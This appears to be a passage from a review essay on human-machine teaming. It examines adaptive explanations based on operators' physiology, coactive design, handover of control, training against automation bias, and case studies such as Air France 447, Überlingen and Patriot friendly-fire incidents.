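One framework estimates workload from brain signals and pupil size, stress from heart signals and skin conductance, and mood from face, gaze and voice. The system converts each reading into overlapping categories. For example, a workload of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as two-thirds "high" and one-third "medium". Rules then combine these categories with the system's recent performance to estimate the operator's trust. High workload, high stress and a negative mood together indicate low trust. The system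 uses this estimate to adjust the timing, length, detail or medium of its explanations. An overloaded drone operator might hear only that the path is clear and the certainty high, then get a detailed interactive map when the situation is calmer.

Fernando and colleagues present this as a concept and leave testing to later work. Some of its rules look doubtful. One treats high workload alone as a sign of low trust, although a busy operator may trust the system completely. When the AI has performed badly, the suggested responses include reassurance and confidence indicators to restore trust, even though calibrated trust should fall. The paper calls for safeguards against miscalibrated trust, but the loop's stated goal is to raise trust.

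### Trials in the cockpit

Some of the few working prototypes come from aviation. *FOCUS* (Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for a pilot flying alone who is startled or surprised. Startle is a reflex triggered by something sudden and intense, such as a lightning strike, while surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. To calm the pilot, the assistant brightens and dims the cockpit lights in a ten-second breathing rhythm and vibrates a wristband like a slow heartbeat. To restore awareness, it tracks the pilot's gaze and draws a box around any important flight reading the pilot hasn't looked at for too long. The box should disappear when the pilot looks at it.

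Five professional pilots tried the assistant in an Airbus A320 simulator. All five faced a lightning strike on the final approach, and three also faced cargo breaking loose after take-off. The red boxes were the most successful part. One pilot had missed a change in speed until the assistant pointed it out, and another said the assistant saved him time. But the eye tracker sometimes failed to register that a pilot was looking at a reading, so boxes stayed on the screen, and pilots found it confusing when they built up.

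The calming functions worked less well. Pilots said they were too busy to follow the breathing lights, and none noticed the vibrations during the exercises. They also had no attention to spare for the screen that showed their heart rate and was meant to explain why the assistant had switched itself on. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had earlier reported, from a simulator trial with forty pilots, that pilots could apply a startle-management technique effectively. FOCUS automates the calming step of that technique. However, helicopter pilots surveyed for *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations* worried that critical situations leave too little time for another such method.

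The trial had no comparison group, so it shows what pilots thought of the assistant but little about whether they flew better. It also lacked the first step of the loop, a startle detector, so a person behind the scenes played that part. Two of the designers have since worked on that step. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) reports that machine learning can reliably use bodily signals to tell the two reactions apart.

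*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that adapted its help using real sensor data, though on a preflight checklist and not in an emergency. Sensors under a virtual-reality headset shone near-infrared light into the pilot's forehead to measure blood oxygen in the brain. The system used ten seconds of data at a time to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded. A language model then chose between text, speech and a virtual hand pointing at the next control, and gave an overloaded pilot only essential information.

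Eight licensed pilots completed the checklist with adaptive guidance, with randomly varied guidance and with no guidance. Adaptive guidance produced more "optimal" readings for working memory, which it was designed to improve, than either alternative. For perception, random guidance did better than adaptive guidance, and attention did not change. Yet pilots made about one and a half times as many errors with adaptive guidance as with the checklist alone, perhaps because the tips made them complacent. The abstract reports shorter completion times, but the difference was not statistically significant.

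### What can go wrong with adaptive help

A bodily signal rarely has a single meaning. In *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026) found that student pilots' heart rates spiked briefly during demanding phases of flight, while their skin conductance rose steadily. A system with a fixed threshold for skin conductance might therefore classify most pilots as stressed by the end of a flight. Inferring what someone knows is more ambitious than inferring stress. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes an attempt to do so with six sensors and 31 people in an aircraft simulation, only seven of whom had flown an aircraft. A model trained on such a group may be inaccurate for professional pilots.

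The problem is worse when the event is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of startles and gives a false alarm in only 1% of ordinary minutes. If a pilot is startled once in 10,000 minutes of flying, the detector will raise about 100 false alarms for each startle it catches. The same detector would look excellent in a simulator where researchers arrange a startle in every session.

Each false alarm also changes the cockpit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected changes in a system's behaviour can confuse people and that frequent ones can undermine their control. Practised operators know where to look on a display, and they lose that advantage when it rearranges itself during an emergency. The rearrangement may also raise the workload that the sensors are measuring, which could trigger another change. FOCUS limits this risk by leaving the instruments in place and letting the pilot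 cancel its help, though a startled pilot may not think to cancel it.

Another objection is privacy, which Fernando and colleagues do not discuss even though their framework would record brain activity, facial expressions and tone of voice. An employer could use these records to judge who copes badly with stress, and a lawyer could ask for them after an accident. The trauma doctors were already uneasy about a permanent record of the advice they had overridden. Operators who fear how others will use the data may refuse the sensors or try to appear calm, which would make the inference even less reliable.

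A system can learn useful things about the operator without body sensors. Swaroop and colleagues could use people's earlier answers to identify those who over-relied on the AI. Once a doctor had chosen, the trauma display could have drawn attention to a recommendation only if it differed from the doctor's choice. An operator can also press a button to ask for less detail, which takes a moment but makes clear what they want.

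## Dividing the work, directing the system and taking back control

Operators need to be able to change what a system does, as well as reduce the detail it shows. How easily they can do so depends on how its designers divided the work between people and machines. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better. Designers have used similar lists ever since to assign tasks.

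In the flood search described earlier, such a list would assign the routes to the planner, because it calculates quickly, and the video to the operator, because people are good at spotting someone on a roof. The search could fail even if both did their parts well, because each task needs results from the other while both are under way, and the list doesn't specify who should pass on what, or when. If the operator sees a stranded family, the drone should circle back, which changes the route. If the planner sends the drone home, the operator loses the video of the family.

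*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) makes this mutual reliance, or interdependence, the starting point for designing human-robot teams. It cites the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who noticed that the problems of coordination vanish if one takes task assignment literally, although they vanish only from the plan.

Johnson and colleagues call interdependence "hard" when one member cannot do the job without the other. For example, the planner cannot recognise a family on a roof, so it needs the operator. Interdependence is "soft" when help would make the work faster or safer but is not essential, as when the operator tells the planner, unasked, that the wind has picked up. In the researchers' experience, good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle soft interdependence. People under stress probably stop giving unrequested help first,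 because it is peripheral to their own task.

Meeting one need can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, when the drones' routes are automated, the operator no longer steers the drones but needs a way to steer the planner.

### Seeing, predicting and directing

In coactive design, designers work out what team members must be able to see, expect and change to manage each dependency. Observability means that each member can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means that each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means that each can influence what the other does. All three apply in both directions, and the aim is to have enough of each, not as much as possible. The table applies them to the drone that must turn back within three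 minutes when the planner, relying on an old forecast, would turn it back in seven.

| Requirement | What the operator needs | What the planner needs | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | To see the planned turn and the age of the forecast | The current wind | The reason the turn is so late |
| Predictability | To know that the planner won't move the turn without notice | To know whether the operator will handle the turn | The rule that sets the time of the turn |
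| Directability | A key that turns the drone now, or a field for the real wind | A way to ask for the wind or prompt the operator to act | No control over the drone |

An explanation can therefore improve observability and predictability at most. It can help the operator choose the right control, because someone who knows that the wind forecast is at fault will correct it instead of redrawing the route. It may also influence the operator, which Johnson and colleagues would count as the machine directing the person. But it gives the operator no power over the machine. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already said that designers should build in observability and directability from the beginning, and they counted knowing what the system will do next as part of observability.

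A 2013 robotics contest shows why operators need directability as well as the ability to see and predict what a robot will do. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had 26 teams remotely operate a simulated humanoid robot on disaster tasks such as attaching a hose to a tap, with a network delay of at least half a second. Johnson's team recorded a successful grasp of the hose as a script and played it back. This kept failing because the robot could not check its grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then made the script run one step at a time and display the next movement, so that the operator could see and predict what the robot would do. But an operator who saw a bad grasp coming could still only abort and write a new script. The method worked once the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

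In its five hose runs, the team used about ten scripts per run, and only half of the scripts ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused nine times per run to check the robot and corrected seven of its actions. Eight of the 50 scripts failed anyway, but the team recovered each time. The team had also kept a way to move the robot's joints one by one. Operators hardly ever used this for the arms, but Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without it. The team won the contest with 52 of 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up.

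The contest winners are not neutral judges of their own method, and better walking software may explain part of their lead. Each run also lasted up to 30 minutes, which left time for nine pauses. An operator with ten seconds could not work this way, so emergency controls have to be much simpler.

### What team members owe each other

Coordination takes continuous effort. Klein, Woods and colleagues argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) that people who work together agree, mostly without saying so, to pursue the shared goal, repair misunderstandings when they find them, and warn the others before dropping out. The paper calls this agreement the Basic Compact.

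People do much of this without noticing. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still called a staff member to make sure he had seen it, because the technology did not show who had noticed what. If an AI system only puts a warning on the screen, someone else has to check that the right people have seen it.

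Some of the ten challenges conflict. A system should adapt to its teammates, but the more it adapts, the harder it is to predict. It should signal when it is having trouble, but every signal takes time and attention, and an alarm with a fixed threshold usually sounds too early or too late. Giving no signal can be worse. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can correct for the uneven lift without the crew noticing, until it can't correct any further. The crew then takes over late and unprepared, in what Klein and colleagues call a "bumpy transfer of control".

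In 2004, researchers saw no existing or foreseeable automation that could enter fully into the agreement people make when they work as a team. Language models have since made it much easier to talk with a system, but fluent speech does not ensure that the system passes on the right fact at the right moment. Experienced crews often coordinate without speaking. Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, call this implicit coordination, in which people act on what they expect their teammates to do. It is especially useful when workload is high because people need to send fewer messages, and the researchers consider it the main gap in machines' ability to coordinate.

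### An artificial pilot in a three-person crew

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes experiments that tested how an artificial crew member copes with such demands. Three-member crews flew a simulated drone on 40-minute missions to photograph targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled height, speed and heading, and a photographer operated the camera. They communicated by text chat. For each target, the navigator had to send the details to the pilot, the pilot and the photographer had to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer had to tell both of them whether the picture was good. A late message at any of these steps delayed the steps that followed.

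Thirty crews each flew five drone missions. The pilot was a computer program built as a model of human thinking in ten crews, a human novice in another ten, and an experimenter in the remaining ten. The experimenter followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Higher figures are better throughout the table.

| Measure (average) | Artificial pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
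|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 764 | 854 |
| Efficiency in processing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The crews with the artificial pilot had about the same mission scores as those with a novice pilot, and the difference could be chance. But they were less efficient at each target, as measured by the time the drone spent there to get a good photograph. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) draw the same contrast in their account of the experiment, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*. The crews with the artificial pilot also got worse over the five missions, while those with the experimenter as pilot improved.

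Cooke and colleagues report that crews with the artificial pilot requested information more than they volunteered it. A photographer who needs the drone's height must then remember to ask, wait for the answer and read it while the drone approaches the target. If the pilot sends the height unprompted, the photographer can set the camera before the drone arrives. In an earlier experiment with all-human crews, members sent more updates about their own status as they gained practice and tended to ask fewer questions about others' status. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017) found that volunteering information was associated with better team situation awareness and performance.

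The artificial pilot could fly well. It scored 889 in test runs with simple software partners, well above the human average, but only 608 with people. Johnson and Vera (2019) consider the lack of "teaming intelligence" one of the most prominent gaps in intelligent systems. Stowers and colleagues give a similar example from the video game *Dota 2*. Five AI players that had trained only with one another beat human champions as a team, but did worse when they partnered with people.

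The comparison with the experimenter's crews does not isolate the value of good timing, because the experimenter was also a better pilot. The artificial pilot stopped interacting in four missions, and the researchers had to estimate the scores for those missions. It understood so little ordinary language that participants wrote to it from a template. A current language model would presumably understand ordinary language, but it would still have to work out when the photographer needs to know the height. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) only simulated the artificial pilot in a later study, *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, and found that crews that performed poorly trusted it less. The lower trust may have been a cause of the poor performance or a result of it.

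### Explanations when the work is shared

In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) found that interdependence between people and systems in simulated environments changed how transparency (disclosing information) and explanation (clarifying it) affected teamwork. An explanation that helps when two members share a task may therefore be of little use when they work apart, and a study that tests only one arrangement could miss this.

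Verhagen also found what he calls first evidence that interdependence affects how well people calibrate their trust, and suggests that they calibrate it more accurately when they act jointly with the agent. A plausible reason is that someone lifting debris with a robot can feel whether it is doing its part, while someone in another room must rely on its reports. In morally sensitive situations, people seemed to prefer more involvement to giving the agent more autonomy. They took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences, which is a different use for explanations from catching errors in seconds.

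Verhagen applied these ideas to a firefighting robot. Firefighters usually steer such robots by camera, which is difficult in smoke. His robot instead proposes and explains intermediate destinations while driving towards them on its own. He acknowledges that his studies paired one person with one agent, so they provide no evidence about larger crews.

### Levels of automation and the price of failure

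Levels of automation are a common way to describe the division of work. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined ten. At the lowest, the person does everything. Higher up, the computer suggests an action, acts if the person approves, acts unless the person vetoes it, or acts and reports afterwards. At the highest, it acts without consulting or informing the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) added that designers can automate four stages to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

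"Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation" (Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. The more the automation did, the better people performed in routine conditions, and their workload tended to fall. But they also performed worse when the automation failed, and their situation awareness was lower. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions. This fits the out-of-the-loop problem described earlier.

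Whether the trade is worthwhile depends largely on how often the system fails. Suppose that a modest aid leaves people wrong in 5% of routine cases and 30% of the cases where it fails, while a more powerful one leaves them wrong in 2% and 60%. If f is the share of cases in which either aid fails, the two produce equally many errors when

0.05(1 − f) + 0.30f = 0.02(1 − f) + 0.60f

which gives f ≈ 0.09. The powerful aid is better as long as it fails in fewer than about 9% of cases. If an error during a failure does ten times as much harm as a routine one, the limit drops to about 1%.

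The trade-off may not hold everywhere. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) did not find it when they tested trained operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Many of the earlier experiments used simpler tasks, and professionals in a full control room may have other ways of staying informed.

A single level also describes little of how a person and a system work together. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) call levels of autonomy an incomplete basis for design because they neglect interdependence. For example, two drone planners could share a level because both act unless the operator vetoes them. If one announces the turn and lets the operator move it, while the other shows only a countdown and a cancel button, the operator's job is quite different. The National Academies committee adds that people have misread the levels as implying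 a conflict between human and machine control.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers detected that the speed readings disagreed and stopped relying on them. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a mode without the usual protection against a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

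| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | The co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds and mentions alternate law |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 1½ min | The captain returns from his rest, and the stall warning stops soon afterwards |
| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends |

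The crew saw the effects of the fault, but they received no message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot which way to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and at times it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning was a sound, and no instrument showed the angle at which the wing met the air. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated that angle as invalid and silenced the warning. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its deepest and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

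The pilots had to work out that the speeds were false, that the climb was dangerous, that the stall was real and that they had not necessarily recovered when the stall warning stopped. According to the BEA, the aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings were largely correct again by about then, but the pilots never recognised the stall.

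A good explanation in the first few seconds might have read "Speeds disagree, probably ice. Hold pitch and thrust." It would have spared the crew some diagnosis and perhaps discouraged the climb. The BEA's list of factors behind the accident included the lack of a clear display of the disagreement. But knowing why the autopilot had disconnected was evidently not enough, because one pilot had identified the loss of the speed readings within 11 seconds and the crew still did not carry out the procedure for it.

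An explanation of the disconnection could not have revealed the stall either, because the stall began afterwards. To detect it, the pilots needed a live display of the wing's angle to the air, which the BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring. They also needed to predict how the aircraft would behave in its new mode, alternate law. In normal mode, the computers would have kept the same nose-up commands from causing a stall, but in alternate law they did not. The pilot who mentioned alternate law named the mode correctly, but someone can know the name without knowing what will happen when a pilot pulls back on the stick.

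The aircraft was almost perfectly directable, since it did what the pilot commanded, but directability helps only an operator who knows what to ask for. The two pilots had more trouble directing each other. Their control sticks were not mechanically linked, so the second pilot could not feel his colleague pulling the nose up. He told his colleague to go back down and later briefly took control, but his colleague took it back without saying so.

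Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, so the design did not make the accident inevitable. The BEA also cited surprise and the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, and a better message would not have fixed either problem.

### Designing a handover

The most obvious improvement is to warn the operator earlier. A warning has to leave enough time for everything that follows it:

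warning time ≥ noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + taking effect

If a drone operator needs 80 seconds for the first four and the drone needs 20 to turn, the warning has to come at least 100 seconds before the last safe moment. But people vary. If the total time follows a bell curve with an average of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 30, a warning 100 seconds ahead comes too late half the time, and a warning 150 seconds ahead comes too late about one time in twenty. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) found that people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control even when there was no emergency.

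Klein and colleagues want automation to signal when it is having difficulty or nearing the limit of its authority, before it fails. An automated planner could flag that its forecast is old long before any battery runs low. This works for problems that build up gradually, but it would have helped less on Air France 447, where the autopilot lost its data within seconds, without a gradual decline that it could have signaled.

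A gradual transfer lets the system keep part of the work while the operator takes over the rest. The planner could keep flying two drones while the operator deals with the third. In the robotics contest, operators could increase their involvement as the ground got rougher without a major change of mode. Gradual transfer may help because operators don't always have steady control as soon as they take over. In an experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers who took over from an automated car needed roughly 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

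Partial control can also be dangerous, because the operator may not know which part the system has kept. In alternate law, for example, the computers still helped to fly the aircraft but no longer prevented a stall, and the BEA thought the crew might have had difficulty understanding what the change implied. A gradual transfer therefore needs a display that clearly shows what the system has stopped doing.

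Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody takes over. Johnson and colleagues describe a robot by Terrence Fong that showed its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. A drone can fly home and a car can pull over, but an airliner cannot stop. If its speed readings fail, a sensible fallback might be to hold the nose angle and thrust briefly, which is roughly what the pilots' procedure requires. The fallback should not depend on the data that failed. For example, a drone that automatically turns home at a time calculated from the old forecast will still run out of power.

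Finally, everyone has to know in advance whether to follow the person or the machine when they disagree. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, and seconds later their collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo jet, followed their own system's instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. German investigators found that the rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory.

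International rules now state clearly that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. People remain in charge in the sense that they made this rule in advance, when they had time to weigh it. The rule is suitable here because the system coordinates its advice between the two aircraft and a needless climb does little harm.

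## Training and rehearsal before the emergency

Pilots learn the rule on collision warnings long before they need it. Christopher Miller proposes that operators likewise learn most of what they need to understand about an AI system during training, briefings and debriefings. Organisations often automate a job because people have too much to do, so operators may be least able to study a system when it is doing the most work.

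### What can move out of the emergency

In the flood search, the drone operator could learn most of what matters about the route planner beforehand.

| What the operator needs to know | When they can learn it |
|---|---|
| The planner relies on a forecast and does not measure the wind | In training |
| It turns drones back too late when the headwind is stronger than forecast | In training, by watching it happen |
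| It flies a drone home by itself if the radio link fails | In training |
| The wind may strengthen this afternoon | In the briefing |
| The forecast is an hour old and the turn is due in seven minutes | Only during the search |
| Why the planner chose the northern sector first | In the debriefing, if the choice was sound |

The display has to show the system's current state and confidence, because operators can't learn these before the event. But training can make the display shorter. Operators will see "Forecast 60 min old" as a minor detail rather than a warning unless they have seen the planner strand a drone in a headwind. Trainers can also show them how often the system has been right when it was 60% confident, so they can interpret that figure when it appears.

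### When the system changes after training

Miller's plan works only if the system behaves in an emergency as it did in training. The National Academies committee warned that a system that keeps learning may not. Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, add that some updates are too small to notice, while others change a system radically, sometimes from one day or hour to the next. The people working with it may not know what changed and may be unable to postpone the update. Dubrow and Orvis would select people who adapt quickly and tolerate ambiguity, and train them in perspective taking, which means working out how a situation looks from another's position. Their paper is conceptual and tests none of this. They also favour people who trust readily, which seems risky in a job that includes catching the system's errors.

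In "Updates in Human-AI Teams" (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate version of an AI system can make the team perform worse if its behaviour no longer matches what users have learned. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, all in strong wind, and an operator who knows this catches 90 of them. The new version makes 50 errors, but in conditions where the operator doesn't expect them, so the operator catches only 10. Uncaught errors rise from 10 to 40.

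Organisations have some control over this. They can keep one version in service between training cycles, test each new version on the cases where earlier ones failed, and brief operators on the differences. These measures delay useful fixes, and they don't help much with a system that keeps learning while in use.

### Practising with a system that fails

Operators seem to learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it might. In "Misuse of Automated Decision Aids" (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

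Training with one kind of automation failure may not protect people against other kinds. Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours with one of three automatic systems: one that was fully reliable, one that sometimes misdiagnosed faults, or one that sometimes missed them. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with a system that sometimes misdiagnosed faults and sometimes missed them. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Training had also produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test.

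Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) tried teaching people about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. After the training, people made fewer errors from following wrong instructions, but they still missed events the system failed to announce. An air-defence crew would therefore need to practise with missiles the system fails to detect as well as with false alarms.

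Practising with the system can improve coordination. In a 36-person experiment by Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah (2013), people and a robot swapped roles while planning a shared task of placing and drilling screws. Swapping roles increased the time both worked at once by 71% and cut people's idle time by 41%, compared with a method in which people rewarded the robot for good actions. The robot was learning too, so the gain cannot be attributed to the people's training alone. Swapping roles also increased people's trust in the robot, but the experiment did not test whether they would catch its mistakes.

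A structured debriefing looks more promising for learning about failures. Armies use the after-action review, in which a unit compares what it intended with what happened and discusses why. Roli Khanna and colleagues (2022) adapted the method for people assessing an AI agent that played a strategy game. Participants who followed it were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as those who did not. However, they found the faults while reviewing the agent, which is easier than remembering them in an emergency.

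These studies did not compare trained people with and without a deadline, so it is unclear whether the gains survive time pressure. The student-grades experiment by Rastogi and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because its participants had practised beforehand yet still caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had less time. More encouragingly, James Driskell, Joan Johnston and Eduardo Salas (2001) found that the benefits of their stress training carried over to a new kind of stress and to a new task, although their participants had no AI system advising them. A sensible exercise would combine the two approaches by presenting wrong advice under time pressure, but there is little direct evidence that this works.

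### How the Army learned to trust Patriot

The US Army's experience with Patriot shows how training can also teach operators to rely too much on automation. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked with the system on and off since the late 1970s, traces how the automatic mode became normal.

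The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, among ordinary aircraft, where mistaken identity was much more likely, so when the Army introduced it in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley writes that the Army came home confident and then reduced its crews' training and experience. He had warned against this in 1992, so his account favours him, but the Army's own inquiry later criticised the reliance on "rote drills" too.

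The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But the operating protocol was "largely automatic", and crews had learned to trust software suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq they faced only nine missiles among 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile.

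With about 60 batteries in the field, the board estimated that there could have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, and the system mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million sightings, it would produce two false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and 18% of its targets would be friendly. Both assumptions are invented to match the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's finding that friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements. Crews could be right that such errors are extremely rare and still be wrong to trust a given alarm, which an exercise full of incoming missiles cannot teach them.

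After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to add a second check before firing. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

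Training could have taught the officer that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire. He also needed to know which mode the batteries were in at the time, and he could only have learned that from a display or a colleague. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

### The same machine under different rules

The Navy organised Aegis, a similar system that defends warships, quite differently from Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems, both of which can identify aircraft, rank threats and fire without human input.

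| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 makes automatic engagement the default | Prefers decisions by people |
| Training | Drills that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system | A 1991 manual warns that identification equipment may be faulty |
| Fatal error | Two coalition aircraft in 2003, three dead | An Iranian airliner in 1988, nearly 300 dead |

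On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is running automatically. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* still shot down Iran Air flight 655, while they were fighting Iranian vessels and after they had received warnings of an attack. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The Patriot crew had made the opposite error by accepting a false identification from their system.

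The comparison gives good reason to think that an organisation's rules shape how people rely on a machine. It cannot show whose rules were safer, because it counts a handful of accidents without accounting for hours of operation, and because the Army faced fast ballistic missiles that the *Vincennes* did not. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so its warning may be a lesson from that accident rather than evidence of how the crew had trained.

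The accounts also disagree about what part the default mode played in the Patriot losses. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley describes batteries in automatic mode. If a person did confirm the shot, changing the default would not have been enough to prevent the loss. The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It also blamed unreliable identification equipment and poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, problems that crew training could not have fixed.

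*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces both the Patriot and *Vincennes* cases to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. Crews might have learned to restart it through better training, but they might also have learned this by talking with the programmers.

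### Skills that fade

Training can wear off or crowd out other skills. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports from an Army briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". A general described the work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", so practice on the job could not easily make up for this.

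Pilots' thinking skills may fade faster than their manual flying skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. On this evidence, flying a few approaches by hand will not keep a pilot ready to diagnose a failure.

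Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not cover emergencies, and because it was observational, differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

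Simulators help, but Hawley points out that the extreme situations in which people must intervene are the hardest to reproduce. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two losses to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017, he reported that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Crews also moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

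### The US Air Force in 2026

The Air Force now faces these questions with collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that are to fly alongside fighters. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, regards simulations and exercises as the key to trust.

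There is less agreement on what the exercises should teach. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot of autonomous aircraft describes changing from a pilot into "something like a dog handler" with one keystroke. Pilots learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but an autonomous aircraft may do something unexpected that is also right. The test pilot therefore wants operators to expect surprises and judge them on their merits. The pilot proposes an "agent manual" that would cover different aircraft running the same software. It would rate a task by how hard it is for the agent, estimate the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

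Judging whether an agent's surprising action is helpful takes time, so an operator in combat would often need to decide beforehand whether to allow such actions. Suppose nine in ten of the agent's surprises are helpful. Allowing them all does more good than harm on average only if a harmful one does less than nine times as much damage as a helpful one does good. That may be true when the agent is distracting an enemy far from other friendly aircraft, but not when it is flying close to them. Planners could set rules for these situations before a mission and match the agent's permissions to them. They would need accurate failure rates, though, and a crew trained to welcome surprises could end up as trusting as the Patriot crews were.

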